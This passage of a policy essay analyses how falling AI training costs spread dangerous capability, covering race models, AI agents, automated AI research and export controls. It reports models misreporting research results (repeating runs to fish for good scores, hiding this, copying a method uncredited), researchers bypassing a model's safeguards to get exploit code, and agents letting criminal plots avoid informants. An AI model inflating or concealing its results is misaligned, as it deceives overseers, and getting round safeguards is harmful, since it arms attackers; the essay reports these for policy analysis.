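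The table gives the chance that the winner causes a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *e* set to 0.5. A team can make up for a lack of skill by cutting corners on safety when *μ* is 1, but skill almost entirely determines who wins when *μ* is 6.

| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, 2 teams | *μ* = 1, 5 teams | *μ* = 6, 2 teams | *μ* = 6, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
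| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is the middle row, where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only the weaker teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In this model, teams' ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. This is a problem for governments that want developers to publish capability test results, because the public can learn of dangers from the results, but the leading company can also learn how close its nearest rival is. Armstrong and colleagues would rather reduce enmity between teams and persuade them to merge.

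I doubt that falling costs add many teams to a race of this kind. The race model ends when one team wins, and a startup that can now afford to build last year's best model isn't competing for first place. Frontier costs are rising too fast for many newcomers to compete there. The unilateralist's curse describes these latecomers better, since each may decide to build and run a kind of system that the leaders built first and judged too dangerous to use. Latecomers can still affect the race, because if the leaders expect them to reach the same capability soon, the leaders have less reason to wait until they know how to control it.

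### One engineer with many agents

According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a cheap tool does little for a group that cannot organise people to use it. AI agents may change this, because a group that uses them needs fewer people.

The clearest cases come from ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer did most of that project with a team in support, and that the AI cost about $120,000. That engineer thought the job would once have taken a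 team a year or two.

Savings on this scale would make AI development much cheaper for newcomers. In the invented example of the $25 million model, cheaper compute alone cut the total to $15.5 million. If agents also reduced the company's staff bill from $12 million to $1.2 million, including the cost of running the agents, the total would fall to $4.7 million.

For a criminal or terrorist group, having to trust fewer people may matter more than paying fewer wages. Suppose that each person the group approaches has a one-in-five chance of going to the police. A plot that needs ten recruits then has about an 11% chance of staying secret, compared with 64% for a plot that needs two. Replacing recruits with AI agents removes the risk that those recruits will report the plot. A company that rents out the agents may still report it, but nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private machine.

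The rewrites are weaker evidence about harmful projects than their size suggests. Both started from a working program, which showed exactly what the new one had to do, and an agent could check within seconds whether the new code behaved the same way. Mistakes had almost no consequences. The engineers also knew the software well enough to tell when an agent had misunderstood it.

Computer crime shares some of these conditions. An attacker can copy a program and test an exploit on it in private as often as necessary, as the researchers who attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3 could. Moving through a live network is harder, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Work with pathogens shares hardly any of these conditions. Cells take days to grow, an experiment can fail for no apparent reason, and somebody has to do the work by hand or own a laboratory that robots can run. An agent could still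 order supplies, keep records and plan the next experiment.

Agents are also still poor at some of the work an organisation does. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capability. A group that fails because its leader makes bad decisions, as Aum Shinrikyo's did, would not obviously do better with many agents that obey that leader.

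### AI that does AI research

AI developers already use agents for much of their programming. If agents could also invent better training methods, AI would directly lower the cost of the next AI system, which might be even better at inventing them. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*.

Epoch AI tested whether models can invent training techniques themselves (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test needed a real discovery that the models had never seen, so Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, without internet access, to find a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

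Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the task, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets luck produce a good score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up and Sol left them out, so people had to check everything. Newer models did better, but the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without mentioning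 it. None of the models fully matched the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They found two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central question of each. The agent had six days, access to the open web, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing credits for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

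The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed badly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed ideas much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after trying them on tiny or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. Automated reviewers criticised the work over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, but the agent just added caveats and carried on. It also spent less than half its budget and ignored the length limit.

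Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. This makes it less likely that the first agent failed only because it was badly set up.

Agents do much better when their success can be measured with a number. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to reduce the steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard, in 153 runs without human help. The models started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, when the best claimed result was 2,600. Most of the changes that worked were to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each step. Such savings directly lower fixed-capability cost, and agents' lack of judgement may not hold them back much in this part of AI research.

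### How much faster research already goes

An AI company can speed up its research with agents that do only part of its researchers' work. The time spent on the remaining work limits the speedup. If engineering takes up half the time in a research project and agents reduce that half to almost nothing, the project goes about twice as fast. If engineering takes up 80% of the time, the project goes about five times as fast.

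Anthropic seems to be getting a benefit of roughly this size. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with around 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

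Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's study. She points out that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted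 the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The extrapolation requires agents to improve at the work they now do badly, and there is less evidence for that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, some of which call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026), a survey of public data from August, found that the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply, but it found no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of optimizations. Optimizations are closer to what makes training cheaper, though companies may be keeping their best ones to themselves.

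The effect on proliferation depends mainly on who gets the better methods. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches a capability 3.6 years after the leader if efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of that improvement and everyone shared the results, the delay would shrink to 1.8 years, giving governments half as long to prepare.

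But the leading developers may not share their results. They have the best unreleased models and far more chips to run them on, so research done by AI could widen their lead for as long as they keep the results secret. Anthropic said it made its redactions to remove information that could accelerate other developers. This secrecy delays the fall in costs for everyone else, but costs could fall suddenly once an employee leaves with the ideas, a thief copies them or a rival's AI agents rediscover them.

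### Weak systems, strong guards and cheap safety

A system that small developers can afford may be too weak to cause a disaster. To do great damage against its owner's wishes, it would have to get past the people who run it and the security and AI systems of other organisations. A model that costs $1 million to train will always be behind the frontier. Such models may never become dangerous if defences improve as fast as they do, but they eventually will if defences stay where they are.

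Weak systems could even help a little by failing early, in ways that people survive and learn from. If developers admit to small accidents, a few of them might teach more about control than years of theory.

Defenders might also use stronger systems to contain weaker ones. In a footnote, Toner considers using each generation of models against the one before, for instance by developing vaccines with a newer model against viruses engineered with an older one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, as part of a wider effort to adapt. The approach requires the strongest systems to be under control themselves, which is in doubt. Somebody also has to deploy them across hospitals and power stations before the weaker system causes trouble. They might work well against a runaway agent that spreads through computer networks but badly against one that helps release a pathogen.

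Safety methods may get cheaper as well. Suppose ten leading developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and 90 developers with smaller budgets follow. The risk from all 100 depends almost entirely on how careful those 90 are.

| Chance of disaster for each of the 90 followers | Chance of at least one disaster among all 100 |
|---|---|
| 3%, because they have no safety staff | 94% |
| 1%, the same as the leaders | 63% |
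| 0.1%, because they use better methods that the leaders published | 17% |

A leader that publishes a good method of control can therefore reduce the danger from people it has no contact with. This is a reason to treat safety research differently from capabilities research. The two are often hard to separate, however, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful.

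AI might speed up safety research too. Anthropic set nine AI agents to work in parallel on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the projects that report an improvement on a limited human comparison. But the problem had a clear score, which much safety research lacks. If an agent exaggerates how much faster its training method is, the mistake wastes some money and shows up the next time someone trains a model, but a mistake about how safe a system is may show up only after the developer has released it.

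### Obedient systems in many hands

If the safety research succeeded completely, every system would do what its owner wants and *q* would be zero. The owners' intentions would then matter again, and more than before. A terrorist can't do much with a powerful system that ignores orders, but could use a reliable one to do the work of a staff of scientists and engineers around the clock, without the risk that someone would object or inform on the others.

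A method that makes AI obedient to prevent accidents from its builders' mistakes could also make it more dangerous when malicious people control it, unless the system also refuses some orders. Someone who has an open-weight model can usually train it to stop refusing while keeping it obedient.

Governments, as well as terrorists, might misuse such systems. A government with enough obedient agents could run its police and army without persuading as many people to serve. If rival governments had the same agents, each could fear that another would strike first. Some people who expect the systems to stay under human control therefore still want very few actors to hold the most powerful ones, even though they consider a small group with that much power dangerous in itself.

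## How long controls can hold as costs fall

Sytsma's framework, which the research organisation RAND published in August 2026, treats limiting dangerous AI to a few actors as an enforcement problem. As falling costs give more actors a reason to seek a capability, a government has to stop all but the number it is willing to tolerate.

### More actors to keep out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability costs $1 billion, that 30 states, companies and other groups would pay that much for it, and that the rules let 20 of them have it. Suppose also that every year the price falls by two-thirds and the number of willing buyers triples.

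| Year | Price | Actors who would pay | Actors to keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | $333 million | 90 | 70 |
| 2 | $111 million | 270 | 250 |
| 3 | $37 million | 810 | 790 |

If keeping out one actor costs $1 million a year and the government can spend $300 million a year, the controls fail after a little over two years. An export control that made the capability ten times as expensive would delay that failure by about two years. Cheaper enforcement could delay it longer. If policing four times as many actors cost only twice as much, the same budget would sustain the controls for just over five years.

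Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. For instance, checking the records of a few chip makers or DNA suppliers takes far fewer inspectors than visiting all their customers.

According to Sytsma, a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. A plausible reading of these conditions is that the price must keep falling, enough excluded actors must want the capability at the lower price, and the cost of stopping them must outgrow what the government can spend. Governments have the least influence over the first condition. The second does not always hold, since most countries that acquired centrifuges never used them to build bombs.

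### How long a feared group must wait

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to develop and the group a government fears most can spend $1 million. The cost has to fall 1,000-fold before the group can afford it. If the cost falls *r*-fold a year, a simple version of Pilz and colleagues' model gives a wait of ln(1,000) / ln *r* years.

The table shows how long the group must wait at three rates of decline in training costs, taken from the range of estimates. It also shows how much longer the wait becomes if a control makes the capability ten times as expensive, and how large a price increase would add five years.

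| Yearly fall in price | Wait | Added by a tenfold price rise | Price rise needed to add five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 2.1 years | 243-fold |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years | 0.8 years | 3.2 million-fold |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 780 million-fold |

A tenfold price rise delays the group by the same amount of time regardless of the capability's cost or the group's budget. The delay happens only once, so to keep the capability unaffordable to the group permanently, the government would have to raise the price every year as fast as technology lowers it.

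Slowing the fall in price would delay the group far more. If a policy slowed the decline from 20-fold to 3-fold a year, the group would have to wait four years longer. At the 20-fold rate, a control would have to raise the price about 150,000-fold to cause the same delay.

These waits are too short insofar as salaries and data do not get cheaper as fast as compute. They can also be far too long, because the group doesn't have to train the model itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models an actor with several ways of getting an equivalent system, such as theft, distillation or a foreign developer's release. Each becomes available at a random time, and the actor uses whichever comes first.

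Closing one route to a model achieves little while a faster one is open. Suppose somebody publishes an equivalent model after eight months on average, and theft alone would take ten years on average. In Commey's model the rates of the two routes add up, so the group waits about seven and a half months on average. Perfect security against theft would add only two weeks. If governments stopped publication but not theft, the average wait would rise to 4.7 years when prices fall threefold a year, and to about two years when they fall 20-fold, because the group could eventually afford to train its own model. If the developer publishes the original model's weights on the first day, there is no wait, however fast prices fall.

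Controls delay defenders too. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. If the developer had published the model at the start, the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would also have access by then. But casual attackers, who lack other routes, would get almost all of their access from publication.

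These rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy can be anything from strict control to nearly unrestricted release, depending on the values chosen. A government could still try to measure the rates that matter. If a model would mainly help casual attackers, restricting it can work well even if spies and organised criminals quickly get around the restriction.

### What each control acts on

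Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets helps to compare the controls that governments use or might use.

| Control | Target | Effect of falling costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Mainly the frontier | Fewer chips are enough for any fixed capability |
| Compute thresholds in law | The frontier | Dangerous models drop below the threshold |
| Security for model weights | Whichever model it protects | Attackers can eventually train or download an equivalent |
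| Limits on open release | A fixed capability | More developers have to comply |
| Limits on publishing algorithms | Both | Costs fall more slowly until others find the same methods |
| Controls on physical inputs | A fixed capability | Little direct effect |

Chip controls have the longest record of any such controls in AI, and people disagree about how well they have worked. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that they can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) goes further, arguing that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening controls, perhaps because the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, self-sufficient systems and give them away. It adds that even after Washington allowed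 some exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it in order to create demand for Chinese chips.

A narrowing gap does not show that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. An article in Just Security estimates that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and attributes part of that gap to America's advantage in compute. Seven months is a short delay if the aim is to stop a rival, but it could be useful to people repairing software.

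Chip controls do much less against small groups. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the computing that attackers would need to repeat known disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with small open models. Ten V100s, older Nvidia chips that export controls did not cover, would exceed the upper estimate for every campaign and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Puri did not show that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully, and none of the campaigns would be as catastrophic as a pandemic. But Puri also found that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, so ten old chips may soon be enough for harmful tasks that are beyond them now.

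How long chip controls last also depends on politics. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as torn between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expected a policy between the two. If a government allows chip exports as part of a bargain, it cannot easily reverse the decision. As Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, the chips will already have left the country.

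### Thresholds and stolen weights

Some laws apply extra rules to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold a year, somebody can build an equivalent model below the threshold after about two years. If it falls 16-fold a year, they can do so after ten months.

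If lawmakers kept lowering the threshold, they would soon be regulating ordinary businesses. Puri compared the attack campaigns with common uses of computing, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customers' calls and training a product recommendation system, and found that every one took more compute than any of the campaigns. A limit strict enough to stop the attackers would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate work.

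A threshold meant to identify frontier models has the opposite problem. The leading developers' training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, many of them no longer close to the frontier. Lawmakers would need to raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, but lower it to keep covering a given capability as costs fall, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

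Security for model weights can protect both frontier and older models, but it adds less time as training gets cheaper. In the $1 billion example, even perfect security with no open release keeps the capability from the group for at most 6.3 years at the threefold rate and 1.7 years at the 60-fold rate, because the group can then train its own model. That is still much longer than if a thief posted the weights online in the first month.

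### Release, rented access and publication

For most groups, the shortest route to a dangerous system is to download an openly released model, and limits on open release act on that route. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, so the limits have to apply before publication. As costs fall, more developers have models worth restricting, and any one of them can undo the restraint of all the others by publishing its weights.

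A developer can also give defenders a head start and publish later. In Commey's model, this succeeds only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the developer publishes and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take six months on average and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a six-month head start succeeds 52% of the time. A one-year head start succeeds 64% of the time, and an unlimited one only 68%, because adversaries may still find a substitute first. If defenders worked twice as fast, a six-month head start would succeed 74% of the time.

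Customers who rent access can pass it on or use it to train their own model. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) discusses a press report that OpenAI and Google served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as having likely ties to the Chinese military. This was legal because the relevant export rules did not cover subsidiaries. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges on some 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

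Companies that sell spyware used similar methods. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a set of shared export rules for weapons and technology with military uses. Some countries stayed out and others enforced the rules loosely, so sellers set up subsidiaries where controls were weaker. The Atlantic Council recommends extending disclosure rules to resellers, investors and owners, and tracking people who move between companies. These measures would make evasion slower and more expensive, but there would be more companies to check as more companies sell capable AI models.

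Of the controls considered here, only limits on publishing algorithms could slow the fall in training costs. MIRI's draft international agreement on superintelligence would restrict research that makes AI more capable. If such a rule reduced the yearly fall in training costs from 20-fold to 3-fold, it would extend how long controls can hold by far more than any plausible rise in chip prices would.

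Secrecy about AI training methods would also be very hard to enforce. Governments can count chips, but people can share ideas by email without an export licence. As with the centrifuge, secrecy would come late, because many of the methods are already public. It could still slow the spread of unpublished methods, but it would also delay useful medical software and could prevent outside researchers from checking whether a system is safe.

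### A floor under the price

Falling training costs weaken controls on physical inputs the least, because those controls do not restrict AI. Suppose an attack needs an AI model, which eventually costs almost nothing, and laboratory equipment and materials, whose price stays at $2 million. A group with $1 million cannot afford the attack, however fast AI gets cheaper. If AI costs fall 60-fold a year, this barrier is much more useful than a tenfold rise in the price of the model, which the fall would cancel within a year.

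The prices of the other inputs may also fall. AI can already replace some of the people a laboratory would hire, and a group may find cheaper equipment or steal materials. Controls on DNA synthesis, for example, have to cover machines that customers can use at home as well as companies that make DNA to order. But governments can watch for these changes and adjust the controls.

Physical controls can therefore hold for a long time against some biological attacks, but they do almost nothing to prevent computer crime, which needs few physical inputs. A government that relied on one policy for both would probably neglect one of them.

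### The American controls of June 2026

The United States tried a voluntary system and then a compulsory one within ten days. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to work out with developers how the government could examine the most capable models early. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with the government's help. The order ruled out using this framework to create a compulsory licence.

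The National Security Agency would decide which models to cover, using classified tests of their cybersecurity ability. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered, although restricting it might be more useful, since defences against pathogens take longer to build than defences against hacking. The order also asked agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the covered models where appropriate.

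On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American export control on an AI model itself rather than on chips. They also note that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories.

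The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it probably used a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that certain exports need a licence. The department had regularly used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never to bar all foreign nationals from a product.

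According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the government had restricted two frontier models to stop a fixed capability that people could already get elsewhere, so the restriction delayed hardly anybody who wanted to use it for an attack. The case for a delay was stronger for Mythos 5's other abilities, which older models lacked.

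Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) cites the reversal as evidence that a country cannot easily sustain such a restriction while similar capabilities remain available elsewhere. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

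The day after the order, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could use it. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this release, and others from Brazil and Japan, as responses to American policy. A leading model can't be trained overnight, so the order can have affected only when and how Z.ai released its model. The order's longer-term effect may be larger, if foreign governments now pay for models that Washington can't switch off. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) adds that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

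Open models would have been harder to handle this way. Officials judged Fable partly by its safeguards, and Anthropic could improve those and switch the model back on. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a government testing an open model has to assume some users will remove its safeguards. They want the government's testing institute to develop suitable tests before the next crisis, because officials without such tests may see a ban as their only choice.

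### Cooperation between the United States and China

Limits on publishing model weights would delay feared groups much longer if both the United States and China imposed them. If American developers alone stopped publishing weights, a terrorist group could still download the leading Chinese model. If Chinese developers alone stopped, the group could use the best American model, which would set it back only about three months. If both stopped, and no one stole or leaked an equivalent model, the group would have to wait until a developer in another country published one or until it could afford to train its own, which might take years.

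Chan proposes this kind of cooperation in *AI risks from non-state actors*. The essay opens a collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Chan suggests common rules on what models may do for users in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so that an attacker can't choose the country with the weaker rules. The two governments would also share information about people who had tried to misuse models, and set up emergency channels in case a terrorist group made an attack look like the work of one of them. Each has a selfish reason to take part, because a pathogen or a computer worm would spread across borders.

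Qi Haotian thinks this could work if the two countries begin with specific dangers and small technical exchanges, without first settling their wider political differences. Qi also warns that controls should not stop poorer countries from using AI. This is a practical concern as well as a moral one, because a government that sees the rules as a way of holding back its economy has little reason to enforce them.

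Governments have agreed to less than the proposals call for. Another participant, Zheng Lefeng, says that the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantial. Later that year the two presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement Zheng calls largely symbolic. Michael O'Hanlon notes that computers and biological laboratories are much less conspicuous than the sites inspectors check under nuclear agreements, and that countries have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

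Rivalry between the United States and China is the larger obstacle to an agreement. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it would stay permanently in second place, and proposes that the United States threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. An agreement aimed only at terrorists would require less of China, since both governments could keep their best models. But it may still require Chinese companies to stop releasing models openly, which has won them customers abroad, while American companies that mostly sell closed models would give up much less. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as more chips, which would weaken its chip controls.

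The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article from August 2026, rejects a nonproliferation treaty for AI. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the nuclear treaty, and attributes most of the restraint elsewhere to American promises of protection. It also reports that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. The count of new nuclear powers is a poor argument against the treaty, because many more countries could have built a bomb in the more than half a century since. The hacking is a better objection, because an agreement could cover only models that developers have not yet released.

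UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) want governments to affirm that this duty covers the help such groups could get from AI. They doubt that anybody can verify how people use a cheap model on their own computers, so they also propose taxing each developer according to how much its model adds to the danger. Developers could reduce the tax by adding safeguards or restricting access, and countries that failed to act would face tariffs. The tax would require a way to measure the danger, which nobody has agreed on, but it would give developers a reason to care about harm their customers do to others.

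An agreement not to publish certain models would be easier to check than rules on how people use them, since anyone can see what a developer has released. A government might still call a deliberate release a leak, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. More countries would also have to agree as costs fall. If a capability costs $1 billion when the United States and China reach it, a developer elsewhere with $50 million could train an equivalent in under three years at the threefold rate and in one year at the 20-fold rate. Zheng therefore wants the two governments to bring any understanding to the United Nations. Other countries would need to join before their developers catch up, and treaty negotiations can easily take longer than that.
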